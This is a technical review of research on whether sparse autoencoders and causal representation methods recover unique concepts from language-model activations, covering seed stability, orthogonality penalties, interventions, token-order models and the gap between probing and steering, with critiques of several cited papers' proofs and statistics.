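Richness makes it possible to identify individual atoms from the data. Inputs that activate colour and shape lie in one plane, and inputs that activate colour and tone lie in another. If the three atoms are linearly independent, the planes meet only along the line spanned by the colour atom, so any other accurate sparse explanation should recover the same line. If colour never appeared without tone, the data could determine only the plane that contains both. The sparse shift theorem has a similar condition for concepts that change together.

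The diversity assumption excludes purely on/off concepts, whose entries take only a few values. Nelson and colleagues had to strengthen it after publication. While translating their proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that the original version was too weak. It required one sufficiently varied batch of codes for each set of active atoms, but the proof also requires the inputs in that batch to activate a common set of atoms in the second SAE.

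To measure the isometry condition, Nelson and colleagues take the matrix of inner products between the selected atoms and average the squared distances of its eigenvalues from 1. An average of zero means that the atoms are perpendicular. But a small average does not rule out exact ambiguity, because a single eigenvalue of zero is enough to cause it. With 80 atoms, one eigenvalue of 0, one of 2 and the rest equal to 1 give an average of 0.025. Their SAEs on a language model score between 0.11 and 0.18, so the measurements do not establish that the condition holds.

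### Three changes to the autoencoder

Nelson and colleagues modify the TopK SAE. The k entries it keeps cannot be negative, so its dictionary often contains pairs of nearly opposite atoms. Their first change is to keep the k entries with the largest absolute values, whatever their sign, so that one atom can replace such a pair.

The second change adds the average described above to the training loss to penalize overlap between atoms that are likely to be active together.

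The third replaces the ordinary encoder, whose single pass is too simple for overlapping atoms. For example, the inner products of (1,1) with the atoms (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1)/√2 are 1, 1 and 1.41. Keeping the two largest selects the third atom and one of the others, so the reconstruction is (2,1) or (1,2) instead of (1,1). The new encoder makes five passes, each using the previous code to correct the entries.

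On synthetic data built from sparse combinations of 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the three changes together made the codes from two runs nearly identical. Nelson and colleagues matched the atoms of the two runs and measured code overlap, the number of atoms active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Overlap was 0.11 for the TopK SAE, 0.49 with signed entries and 0.997 with all three changes. The isometry penalty by itself made no difference here. When the true atoms were clustered, which is harder, overlap rose from 0.15 to 0.87.

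Activations from Pythia-160M gave a different picture:

| Version | Reconstruction error | Dictionary similarity | Code overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Signed entries | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Signed entries and isometry penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| All three changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

Dictionary similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. Signed entries account for the whole gain in overlap. At an overlap of 0.631, two runs share about 31 of the 40 atoms they use for a typical input, compared with about 23 for the TopK SAE. The isometry penalty then reduced the overlap. The five-pass encoder brought it below the starting point, although that encoder reconstructed the activations best.

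The new versions do better on another measure, the distance between matched codes relative to their size, which was 0.49 for the TopK SAE and between 0.21 and 0.30 for the other three. The codes from runs with all three changes therefore probably differ mostly in their small entries.

The penalty did help a separate solver, a standard greedy algorithm that finds codes for a fixed dictionary. Its overlap on Pythia rose from 0.40 to 0.47. This is some evidence that a better-conditioned dictionary makes codes easier to agree on, even if the trained encoder did not benefit. Nelson and colleagues attribute most of the remaining instability to optimisation. The theorem may also not apply, because it needs a reconstruction error close to zero, and 0.15 on activations of length 1 is too large.

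More stable codes were not clearly more useful. The four versions scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on predicting a known concept from a few entries of the code. On a test of removing a spurious correlation from a classifier, the unmodified TopK SAE scored highest, at 0.38, and the version with all three changes scored lowest, at 0.29.

### Retraining and more data

Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in the very large dictionary of an ordinary SAE. According to Nelson and colleagues, however, a 2025 position paper by Song and co-authors, which urges researchers to prioritise feature consistency, argued that TopK SAEs are stable when dictionaries are compared by cosine similarity. The TopK SAE's score of 0.813 above is consistent with that view.

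These findings are compatible. An average cosine includes partial matches for every atom, while a count of recurring features includes only matches that meet some standard. The dictionaries also differed greatly in size. The Pythia results show that two runs can have a dictionary similarity of 0.81 and still differ in many of the atoms active in a given text.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature recurred across 96 TopK SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as recurring in another run if that run contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, features recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but few had rates near that average. Many recurred in almost every run, while a smaller group recurred in almost none.

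The argument that the unstable features share a subspace is based on the geometry of the atoms. The unstable atoms of one run effectively span 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The main directions among the unstable atoms in one run also account for much of the variation among those in another, and a classifier trained to recognise unstable atoms in one run did almost as well on a different run. These results support the idea that separate runs divide the same region differently. But in GPT-2 this region covers more than 450 of 768 dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of any vector's squared length on average.

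They also built a more stable SAE by pooling the features of several runs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the features that recurred most often and training briefly. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. This is useful for researchers who need features that others can find again. It does not settle which explanation is right where the runs disagree, because selecting for recurrence mostly excludes the disputed features. Further training made some of the chosen features less reproducible, which suggests that the less stable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

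Perhaps the runs disagree because they have seen too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They matched encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately. A feature has a counterpart if both matchings choose the same partner, and a strict match if both cosines are also at least 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

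| Tokens | BatchTopK: counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: counterpart | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies the limit on active entries to a whole batch, and ReLU is the standard SAE with a sparsity penalty. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the reference, but most features did not yet have a strict match. Having a counterpart is weak evidence by itself that two features respond to the same content. In one pair with moderate cosines, the feature from the smaller run responded to medical topics, and its counterpart in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

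More data clearly helps, but the figures may overstate the method's consistency. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the feature has the same index in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same initial weights. If they did, runs with different seeds would probably agree less.

By their own theorem, SAEs trained on a sample and on the full data converge to the same features, provided that training finds the optimum and that the optimum is unique up to the order of the features. More tokens reduce sampling error but do not make the optimum unique, so if two dictionaries reach the same lowest loss on unlimited data, the choice between them still depends on the seed.

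### Penalties for overlapping atoms

Overlapping atoms cause much of the ambiguity, so an obvious remedy is to penalize overlap during training. Miller and colleagues add the sum of squared inner products between atoms to the loss of an SAE with 65,536 atoms. To save computation, they apply the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen atoms at each step. They then insert the SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, freeze its dictionary, and fine-tune the language model around it on mathematical problems, so the method changes the model as well as the SAE's description of it.

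Miller and colleagues want interventions on one concept to disturb other concepts less. Suppose each concept's strength is measured by the inner product of the activation with that concept's atom. Adding δ times atom j to the activation then changes the measured strength of concept k by δ times the inner product of atoms j and k. With the atoms (1,0) and (1,1)/√2, adding one unit of the first raises the measured strength of the second concept by about 0.71. Miller and colleagues prove that the average squared inner product between atoms limits how far an intervention's effect on the output can stray from the intended effect.

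The main experiment used 12 features for male first names and swapped one for another while the model solved word problems. Across 3,960 cases, the new name appeared in 62.2% of answers without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strongest penalty. Accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly. The rest of the text changed slightly less with the strongest penalty than with none, but it changed more with the two weaker penalties than with none.

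Miller and colleagues suggest that nearly orthogonal atoms may also improve identifiability. Their SAE uses 20 active atoms, so the classical theorem would require every pair to have an inner product below 1/39, or about 0.026. The Welch bound for a dictionary of this size allows a coherence of about 0.020, so the requirement is very strict but not impossible. Their penalty reduces the average overlap, but the theorem depends on the largest, so one nearly parallel pair is enough to lose the guarantee. The closest evidence on retraining comes from Nelson and colleagues, whose isometry penalty also pushes atoms apart but made the codes on Pythia less consistent.

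Orthogonality also does not show that the atoms are the right ones. The directions (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2 are as perpendicular as (1,0) and (0,1), so the penalty is the same whether the atoms represent colour and tone or their sum and difference. In the steering example, the true columns for colour and tone are 45 degrees apart, so the penalty would be lower for a perpendicular but wrong pair of atoms than for the right pair.

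## Recovering the causal relations among concepts

Even with a perfect dictionary of concepts, an engineer would not know whether changing one concept changes another. For example, in the shop whose copywriters write more warmly about pink products, the engineer would see that colour and tone are correlated but would not know which influences the other.

The arrow also matters for steering. In the shop, changing the colour changes the tone, and an engineer who wants steering to reproduce this effect has to know how much of the tone column to add to the colour column.

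### Why observation leaves the arrow open

Suppose colour, c₁, is Gaussian with variance 1 and causes tone through $c_2 = 0.8c_1 + \nu$, where ν is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. Tone then has variance 1.64, and its covariance with colour is 0.8. Now suppose instead that tone causes colour. Let tone be Gaussian with variance 1.64, and let $c_1 = 0.49c_2 + \nu'$, where ν′ is independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.61. The variances and the covariance are the same as before, and they determine a Gaussian distribution completely. An analyst therefore cannot tell the direction from any amount of data, even by observing colour and tone directly.

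An analyst who has only activations cannot even tell whether there is an arrow, because

$$z = a_1c_1 + a_2(0.8c_1+\nu) = (a_1+0.8a_2)\,c_1 + a_2\,\nu.$$

The right-hand side describes two independent concepts, c₁ and ν, neither of which influences the other. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal et al., 2022) shows that observational data from a linear model can always be explained by independent concepts in this way. Non-Gaussian noise does not solve the problem, because independent component analysis would then recover ν instead of tone.

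### One intervention per concept

Squires and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intervention. A soft intervention changes how a concept depends on its causes. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but lets the concept vary at random. A do-intervention sets the concept to a constant.

Suppose the analyst has an ordinary dataset, one with a perfect intervention on colour, and one with a perfect intervention on tone. Each intervention gives its target a variance of 4. Write Q for minus twice the log density, without constants:

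$$\begin{aligned}Q_0 &= c_1^2 + (c_2-0.8c_1)^2 && \text{(ordinary)}\\ Q_1 &= \tfrac14c_1^2 + (c_2-0.8c_1)^2 && \text{(colour)}\\ Q_2 &= c_1^2+\tfrac14c_2^2 && \text{(tone)}\end{aligned}$$

If the mixing is linear, the analyst can compute each Q as a function of z from the covariance of the activations, without knowing c₁ or c₂. The concepts and the arrow then follow in three steps:

1. $Q_0-Q_1=\tfrac34c_1^2$ is a multiple of a single square, which reveals colour up to scale. $Q_0-Q_2$ is not, so the target of the other intervention must have a cause.
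2. Tone is independent of colour in the third dataset, so Q₂ is a multiple of c₁² plus a multiple of tone squared. Only one multiple of c₁² leaves a single square when subtracted, and the remainder reveals tone.
3. Subtracting the same multiple from Q₀ leaves $(c_2-0.8c_1)^2$, which reveals how tone depends on colour.

Squires and colleagues prove that this works for any number of concepts when both the influences among them and the mixing are linear. The analyst needs a dataset without interventions and one dataset from a perfect intervention on each of the n concepts, but doesn't have to know which concept each intervention targets. In the worst case all n interventions are necessary, though n − 1 would be enough if the concepts were observed.

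Soft interventions reveal less than perfect ones. If the copywriters come to care less about colour, so that the coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the blend "tone minus 0.3 times colour" is independent of colour in the new dataset, just as tone would be after a perfect intervention. We can tell from the data that colour is upstream of something, but not whether it is tone or the blend. In general, soft interventions in linear models reveal only which concepts are upstream of which.

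Nonlinear influences can help. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) requires that no linear combination of concepts can cancel the downstream effect of an intervention. Many nonlinear models satisfy this condition, but the linear shop violates it because tone minus 0.8 times colour does not change when colour changes.

### Nonlinear mixing and nonlinear influences

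*Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) extends the result to nonlinear mixing functions. The differences between the Qs are still log ratios of densities, and the shapes of their level surfaces determine the concepts up to a linear transformation, much as in the proof for selected datasets. The argument for linear mixing then completes the proof. The concepts must be Gaussian and influence one another linearly, and the result no longer covers do-interventions.

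von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, allow nonlinear influences as well. They require two different perfect interventions on each concept, and the analyst must know which datasets form a pair. Dividing the densities of a pair cancels everything except a function of the targeted concept. If that function always rises or always falls, any rival must have a concept that carries exactly the same information.

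| Result | Mixing | Influences | Interventional datasets for n concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | n, plus an ordinary dataset |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Nonlinear | Linear, Gaussian | n, plus an ordinary dataset |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear | Nonlinear | 2n, in known pairs |

For two concepts, von Kügelgen and colleagues need only an ordinary dataset and one intervention on each concept, as long as the distributions do not match by coincidence. Their theorems recover each concept up to an invertible function, so a coefficient such as 0.8 has no fixed meaning. But they prove that an information-based measure of each arrow's strength is the same in every equivalent solution.

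Training can fail to recover concepts that are identifiable in theory. In simulations with nonlinear mixing and five or ten concepts, Buchholz and colleagues reached an MCC of 0.93 to 0.99. On images of ten balls, with the 20 coordinates as the concepts, the MCC was 0.89 and the learned graph had 11 errors on average, compared with 37 for an empty graph. But with linear mixing and interventions that did not shift the mean, the same kind of network scored only 0.05, although the concepts were identifiable and a network restricted to linear maps scored 0.90.

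Language models may have more concepts than activation dimensions, a case that the three results in the table exclude. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per concept can still be enough in this case for linear models with non-Gaussian noise. Covariances no longer contain enough information, however, so the analyst must estimate finer features of the distribution.

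### What would count as an intervention on text

A perfect intervention on tone would leave the products unchanged and set the tone independently of them. For example, the shop could toss a coin for each product to decide whether the copywriter should write warmly or coldly. Editing finished descriptions might also work, because nothing else in the example depends on tone. But the editor might replace "grey" with "silvery", which changes the cause along with the effect, or add more warmth to descriptions of pink products, which makes the intervention soft.

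Colour is harder to intervene on. Replacing "grey" with "pink" in a finished description changes the colour but leaves the cool wording that the copywriter chose for a grey frame. Under an intervention on colour, the equation for tone would still hold, so the wording would become warmer. The edited texts therefore do not follow the distribution that the theorems require. Each edited text and its original make an excellent pair for the sparse shift theorem, but to get interventional data the shop would have to change its products before anyone wrote about them.

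Selecting texts does not solve this either. In the earlier catalogue, half the products are pink, and so are 70% of the products with warm descriptions. A dataset selected for warmth is therefore 70% pink, while an intervention that made every description warm would leave the share of pink products at 50%.

Real rewriting probably changes several concepts at once. For example, a house style might fix the tone, length and formality of every description. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) covers a case like this, with linear mixing and interventions that hold several concepts constant. Its method selects the explanation in which the fewest concepts vary, much as the sparse shift theorem counts changes. This fits text better, but it still requires data with many different combinations of fixed concepts, and a model with thousands of concepts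 would need a great many datasets.

### Using the order of tokens

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, avoid interventions by using the sequence of activations within a text. Let $z_t$ be the activation at token t and $c_t$ the list of n concept values there. Their model is

$$z_t = Ac_t,\qquad c_t = \sum_{\tau\ge1} B_\tau c_{t-\tau} + Mc_t + \varepsilon_t.$$

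The matrix $B_\tau$ contains the effects of concepts from $\tau$ tokens earlier, and $M$ contains the effects of concepts on one another at the same token. The same-token effects cannot form a loop. The noise terms in $\varepsilon_t$ are independent across concepts and tokens.

The order of tokens helps in two ways. Delayed arrows can only point forwards, so their direction is known. Different histories also produce different distributions of current concepts, so the past can serve as an auxiliary label, like the shops in the earlier examples.

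The theorem comes from Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, who allow nonlinear mixing and nonlinear influences. It uses a Markov network, a graph that links two concepts if they remain dependent once all the others are known. There are four assumptions:

- **Smooth, positive density (A1).** The density of the concepts given the past, $p(c_t\mid c_{t-1})$, has three derivatives and is positive everywhere.
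- **Sufficient variability (A2).** The past must change the current distribution in enough different ways. For each past concept $c_{t-1,m}$, collect the derivatives $\partial^3\log p/\partial c_{t,i}^2\partial c_{t-1,m}$ and $\partial^2\log p/\partial c_{t,i}\partial c_{t-1,m}$ for every i, and $\partial^3\log p/\partial c_{t,i}\partial c_{t,j}\partial c_{t-1,m}$ for every linked pair. With E links, 2n + E values of the past concept must give linearly independent lists.
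- **Sparse influences (A3).** No concept i has a neighbour j that is also linked to all of i's other neighbours. In symbols, the set $\Psi(c_{t,i})$ of such neighbours is empty.
- **Different delayed causes (A4).** If two concepts are linked at the same token, their sets of delayed causes differ, $\mathrm{Pa}_d(c_{t,i})\ne\mathrm{Pa}_d(c_{t,j})$.

A1 and A2 support a count of equations like the one for auxiliary labels. Among the explanations that fit the data, the analyst then picks the one whose Markov network has the fewest links. A3 ensures that mixing concepts adds links to the network. It rules out the case where j is linked to all of i's neighbours, because the learned value for i could then include some of j without adding a link. A4 determines the direction of the arrows between concepts at the same token.

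In simulations with 3 to 16 concepts, Li and colleagues reached an MCC of 0.91 to 0.98 when the influences were sparse and 0.79 when they were dense. Song and colleagues state A1 and A2 for three successive tokens, given the token before them. They conclude that in their linear model, the concepts are guaranteed to be recoverable up to permutation and scaling, and so is the causal graph.

### The training loss

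The method is an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder and three terms in its loss:

$$\mathcal L = \underbrace{\mathbb E\sum_t\lVert z_t-\hat z_t\rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb E\lVert\hat\varepsilon_t\rVert_1}_{\text{noise}} + \beta\,\underbrace{\Big(\sum_\tau\lVert\hat B_\tau\rVert_1+\lVert\hat M\rVert_1\Big)}_{\text{influences}}.$$

The reconstruction term requires the code to preserve the activation. For the noise term, the method predicts each concept from its estimated causes and takes what is left over,

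$$\hat\varepsilon_t=\hat c_t-\hat M\hat c_t-\sum_\tau\hat B_\tau\hat c_{t-\tau}.$$

Summing the absolute values amounts to assuming that the noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak than a Gaussian. Song and colleagues avoid Gaussian noise because its distribution would be the same after a rotation. But the sum can be small even when the noise terms are not independent. Shrinking the code would also reduce the sum, as with the sparse shift autoencoder, although weight decay (a general penalty on large weights) discourages this.

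The last term penalises the size of the influences as a substitute for counting links, which would be much harder to optimise. On real activations, Song and colleagues also keep only the largest entries of the code, as in a TopK autoencoder.

### A gap in the linear theorem

The linear model conflicts with the variability assumption. Suppose colour and tone each keep half of their previous value, and colour affects tone at the same token:

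$$c_{1,t}=0.5c_{1,t-1}+\varepsilon_{1,t},\qquad c_{2,t}=0.5c_{2,t-1}+0.8c_{1,t}+\varepsilon_{2,t}.$$

A rival replaces tone with the blend $r_t=c_{2,t}-0.8c_{1,t}$. Substituting gives

$$r_t=0.5r_{t-1}+0.4c_{1,t-1}+\varepsilon_{2,t}.$$

The rival fits every activation with exactly the same noise, but it has a delayed arrow where the true model has a same-token one.

| | True model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
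| Delayed coefficients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 |
| Same-token coefficients | 0.8 | None |
| Sum of coefficients | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Links over three tokens | 9 | 8 |

The rival scores better on both the training loss and the theorem's count of links. Its graph is wrong, and it also mixes the concepts, since its decoder column for colour is $a_1+0.8a_2$.

With smooth non-Gaussian noise, the example satisfies A1, A3 and A4. It fails A2 because the derivative for the pair of colour and tone is always −0.8 times the corresponding derivative for tone alone. More generally, a linear model with n additive noise terms can produce at most 2n linearly independent lists, while A2 requires 2n + E. The three-token version also fails if concepts depend only on the previous token, because the token before the window then directly affects only the first of the three.

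Li and colleagues' theorem can still hold for nonlinear influences, but it does not support the claim that a linear model recovers same-token relations, which is the case Song and colleagues need.

### Simulations at small and realistic scale

Song and colleagues first simulated three concepts and closely recovered the concepts and both influence matrices. The simulation made this easier in two ways. They required M to be lower triangular, which gave the method the correct causal order. Each sequence also had only two steps and began with uniform random concept values. If those values are independent, they could be enough to identify A by Comon's theorem, so the success may not depend on token order.

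With 128 to 1,024 concepts and 50 million samples, the MCC stayed at about 0.9. Earlier methods could not run at this scale. Li and colleagues' method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and iCITRIS, which uses interventions, could not go beyond 16. The main obstacle is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that nonlinear methods compute at every training step. Song and colleagues estimate that evaluating it once at several thousand dimensions would take about ten seconds, and training needs millions of evaluations. In a linear model, the derivatives are the entries of B and M.

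### Relations in real activations

For the main real-data experiment, Song and colleagues trained on activations from Pythia-160M for 50 million tokens, with delays of up to 20 tokens. They compared their method with standard autoencoders on SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders:

| Model | Reconstruction loss (lower is better) | Probing with few features (higher) | Absorption (lower) | Automated interpretation (higher) |
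|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.0110 | 0.656 | 0.0141 | 0.679 |
| TopK SAE | 0.0097 | 0.714 | 0.0280 | 0.682 |
| Temporal model | 0.0108 | 0.674 | 0.0139 | 0.688 |

Absorption is the failure described earlier, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The temporal model performs about as well as the others, as Song and colleagues expected, since SAEBench does not test relations between features. However, their appendix gives the same four scores for a model trained on Gemma-2-2B without delayed effects, so it is unclear which model the scores belong to.

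To test relations, they chose texts with an obvious pattern, such as court documents in which "APPEALS" comes before "AFFIRMED". Each score is the coefficient for the relevant pair of features divided by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The scores were 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML and 2.66 for emails. A regression on ordinary SAE features scored 0.54, 0.94 and 0.74 respectively, but the appendix gives the SAE score as 2.39.

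This measure favours sparse matrices. If one coefficient in 400 is non-zero and those coefficients are all equal, each scores about 20, whether or not it represents a real relation. The temporal model was trained with a sparsity penalty, and the paper mentions no such penalty for the regression, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method finds the real relations.

The strongest relations that they report are delayed ones:

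| From | To | Type | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official terms ("senate", "military") | Formal verbs ("deny", "order") | Delayed | 0.99 |
| Nationalities ("Japanese") | Nouns that follow them ("brands") | Delayed | 0.81 |
| Part of a court citation | A longer part of the citation | Same token | 0.23 |
| HTML and other code markers | Code content | Same token | 0.16 |
| Month | Full date | Same token | 0.02 |

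These are plausible regularities of text, but not clearly causal. "Appeals" and "affirmed" may both appear because the document is a court judgment. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the clearest relations follow explicit syntax. The feature labels are also inconsistent. Feature 1657 represents official terms in one list and tags such as "UTF-8" in another, although Song and colleagues say that both lists use the same setting. Either the lists come from different training runs or the feature responds to unrelated things.

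Nobody knows the true graph for these activations, so the error rate of a recovered graph cannot be measured. Agreement between runs would be a useful minimum check. Song and colleagues trained with three random seeds but do not report whether the same arrows appeared each time.

### How well the assumptions fit transformers

The linear model's fixed coefficients are a poor match for attention, because they give a concept five tokens back the same effect in every text. In a transformer, the effect of an earlier token varies with the content of both that token and the current one, so a pronoun can depend on a name two tokens back in one sentence and thirty tokens back in another. *Priors in Time* (Lubana and Rager, 2025) found that the correlations between concepts in language model activations depend on context, and that the number of dimensions the concepts occupy grows as a text goes on.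 Both findings are evidence against using a single set of coefficients for all positions.

A limit of 20 tokens is also short for a model that can attend to thousands. If the first line of a document establishes that it is a contract, that may affect wording hundreds of tokens later. Unless some concept carries that information forward, its influence ends up in the noise, which is then no longer independent. Song and colleagues also tried delays of up to 100 tokens and found more relations, such as one from "seek" to "opportunity". *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead learns how long each feature tends to persist, which may suit text better than one limit for all features.

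The theorem also requires different concept values to give different activations. The main real-data model has 3,072 features but only 768 activation dimensions, so A cannot be invertible on all concept values. Song and colleagues reply that sparse codes can make it invertible in practice. But sparsity contradicts A1, which requires every combination of concept values to have positive density, because a sparse code allows only combinations in which most values are zero. Laplace noise also violates A1, because its density has a sharp corner at zero.

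Finally, the arrows connect activations at the same layer, but a transformer computes the activation at a later token from the previous layer, not from same-layer activations at earlier tokens. The arrows can therefore describe regularities in how concepts follow one another in text, but they are not steps in the model's computation. Researchers have to study those steps by intervening on the activations.

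## What an identified concept says about the model's computation

Recovering the column for tone shows that a direction in activation space tracks tone in the text. The recovery theorems do not cover whether the later layers use that direction to produce the output.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, z₁ for colour and z₂ for tone, and the later layers compute the score of "lovely" relative to "plain" as 2z₂. A probe that reads z₁ detects colour without error, and (1,0) is the correct column for colour. But adding any multiple of (1,0) to the activation leaves the score unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on colour even though the activation contains it.

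### Detection without influence

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this gap in four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, J the matrix of derivatives of the token scores with respect to the activation, and r a vector with a 1 for each token that expresses a concept and a 0 for every other token. A small step along v changes the total probability of the concept's tokens by about

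$$r^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)Jv=\mathrm{Cov}_p(r,Jv)=\sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r,Jv).$$

The first factor, capacity, is how much the step changes the token scores overall. The second is small when the concept's tokens have almost no probability before the step. The third is positive if the step raises the scores of the concept's tokens relative to other tokens, and negative if it lowers them.

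Capacity was concentrated in few directions. The median effective number of directions was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. Shafran and Geva then trained probes for 50 concepts and restricted each to the 128 directions with the highest average capacity. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, while the median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by between 17% and 118%. They conclude that ordinary probes often rely on directions with little causal effect.

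A probe's weights can steer a concept badly even when the model uses that concept, because detecting and steering generally require different vectors. With the columns (1,0) for colour and (1,1) for tone, the correct probe for colour has the weights (1,−1). Adding that vector raises colour by 2 and lowers tone by 1. A fairer test of whether the model uses colour would intervene along its column, (1,0), which changes only colour.

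Whether a model uses a direction may also depend on the text, so the question should specify the context. Shafran and Geva tested steering on 16,000 passages of web text. Compared with cases where all three factors were high, the effect was 84% smaller where capacity was low and 95% smaller where the concept's tokens were improbable. Where the third factor was low, the same vector could make the concept less likely.

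### Three levels of evidence

In their position paper, Joshi and colleagues apply Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions to interpretability. Their main example is refusal. Let h be the model's representation of a prompt at some layer, and let y record whether the model refuses.

| Level | Question | Quantity | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | $p(y\mid h)\neq p(y)$ | Refusal can be decoded at this layer |
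| Intervention | Does replacing the activations change how often the model refuses? | $p(y\mid do(h:=\tilde h))$ | Changing them affects refusal under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | On a prompt that got past the model's safeguards, what change would have made it refuse? | $y_{h\leftarrow\tilde h}(x_0)$ | That change would have caused refusal on that run |

Evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim at a higher level. A probe that predicts refusal may be detecting a topic that also causes refusal by some other route. An intervention rules out that explanation, but doesn't show that the edited component is the only mechanism. For example, suppose either of two pathways is sufficient to trigger a refusal, so neither is necessary. Switching on the first makes the model refuse, but switching it off has no effect when the second is active.

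Counterfactual questions concern a single run. Pearl's procedure for answering them has three steps: infer the hidden factors behind what happened, change the variable of interest, and recompute the outcome with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that replacing an activation performs only the second step, so most counterfactual claims in interpretability are really claims about interventions.

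This seems too strict for questions about raw activations. Anyone who has the model's weights, the prompt and the random seed used for sampling knows all the hidden factors, and can rerun the prompt with one activation changed. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. For example, the question "Would the model have refused if it had regarded this request as dangerous?" has no definite answer until someone specifies which change to the activations counts as regarding the request as dangerous. An identifiability theorem can help specify that change.

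The theorem does not provide the causal evidence, however. Joshi and colleagues note that their sparse shift autoencoder relies only on associations. Its guarantee is about the representation, and a researcher still has to intervene to find out whether the model uses that representation in its computation.

### A pilot study of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models to see whether researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They assigned each claim one level for what the method can establish and another for what the wording asserts. For example, the activation patching experiments behind many claims count as interventions, while phrases such as "the circuit" count as counterfactual because they imply uniqueness.

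Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% were worded at a higher level than their method (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one level for 41.1% of the claims and two for 12.4%. This mismatch was about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space does not explain it. Its average rate was 64% in papers that searched for circuits and 35% in applied papers.

These figures depend heavily on how one reads a few verbs. Claude Opus 4.5 made the original annotations, with some human oversight. Hedges such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level. Treating 12 claims with conventional phrasing as harmless reduced the rate to 47.0%, and an automated rerun with the same model and a fixed prompt gave 41.9%. Across seven language models, agreement on the level of the wording was 0.56, where 1 is perfect, below the 0.6 threshold Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. All seven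 models agreed on only about a third of the claims.

Joshi and colleagues also classify some terms inconsistently. Their coding rules treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, but their checklist for researchers lists "X encodes Y" as an association. A probing paper that used the word would overstate its evidence by two levels under the rules but be correctly worded under the checklist. The rules classify interchange interventions, which swap part of one text's activation into another's, as interventions, while the checklist classifies them as counterfactual evidence. The pilot shows that the field's vocabulary is ambiguous but, as Joshi and colleagues say, not that the underlying findings are unreliable.

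### Can behaviour single out a steering vector?

Even when an intervention succeeds, its effects may not determine a unique steering vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, call two vectors equivalent if they have the same effect on the output for every prompt x and every steering strength α. They argue that every steering vector has infinitely many equivalents that point in other directions.

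The main proof approximates the effect of steering on the token scores o as linear:

$$o(x,v,\alpha)\approx o(x,0,0)+\alpha J(x)v.$$

1. Take a non-zero vector v₀ in the null space of J, which means that Jv₀ = 0.
2. Then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v₀ to the steering vector does not change its approximate effect.
3. The same holds for v + βv₀ with any number β, which gives infinitely many vectors. Unless v is itself a multiple of v₀, they point in different directions.

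In two dimensions, suppose a single score has J = (1,2). The vector v = (2,0) raises the score by 2. The null space of J contains v₀ = (2,−1), so v − v₀ = (0,1) also raises the score by 2, even though it is perpendicular to v.

The matrix J depends on the prompt, though, and the proof treats it as fixed. Suppose a second prompt has J = (1,1). Then (2,0) raises the score by 2 and (0,1) raises it by only 1, so an analyst can tell them apart. A vector that leaves the score unchanged on both prompts would have to satisfy a + 2b = 0 and a + b = 0, and only (0,0) does. The conclusion therefore needs a nonzero direction that leaves the score unchanged on every prompt, and the proof doesn't establish that one exists.

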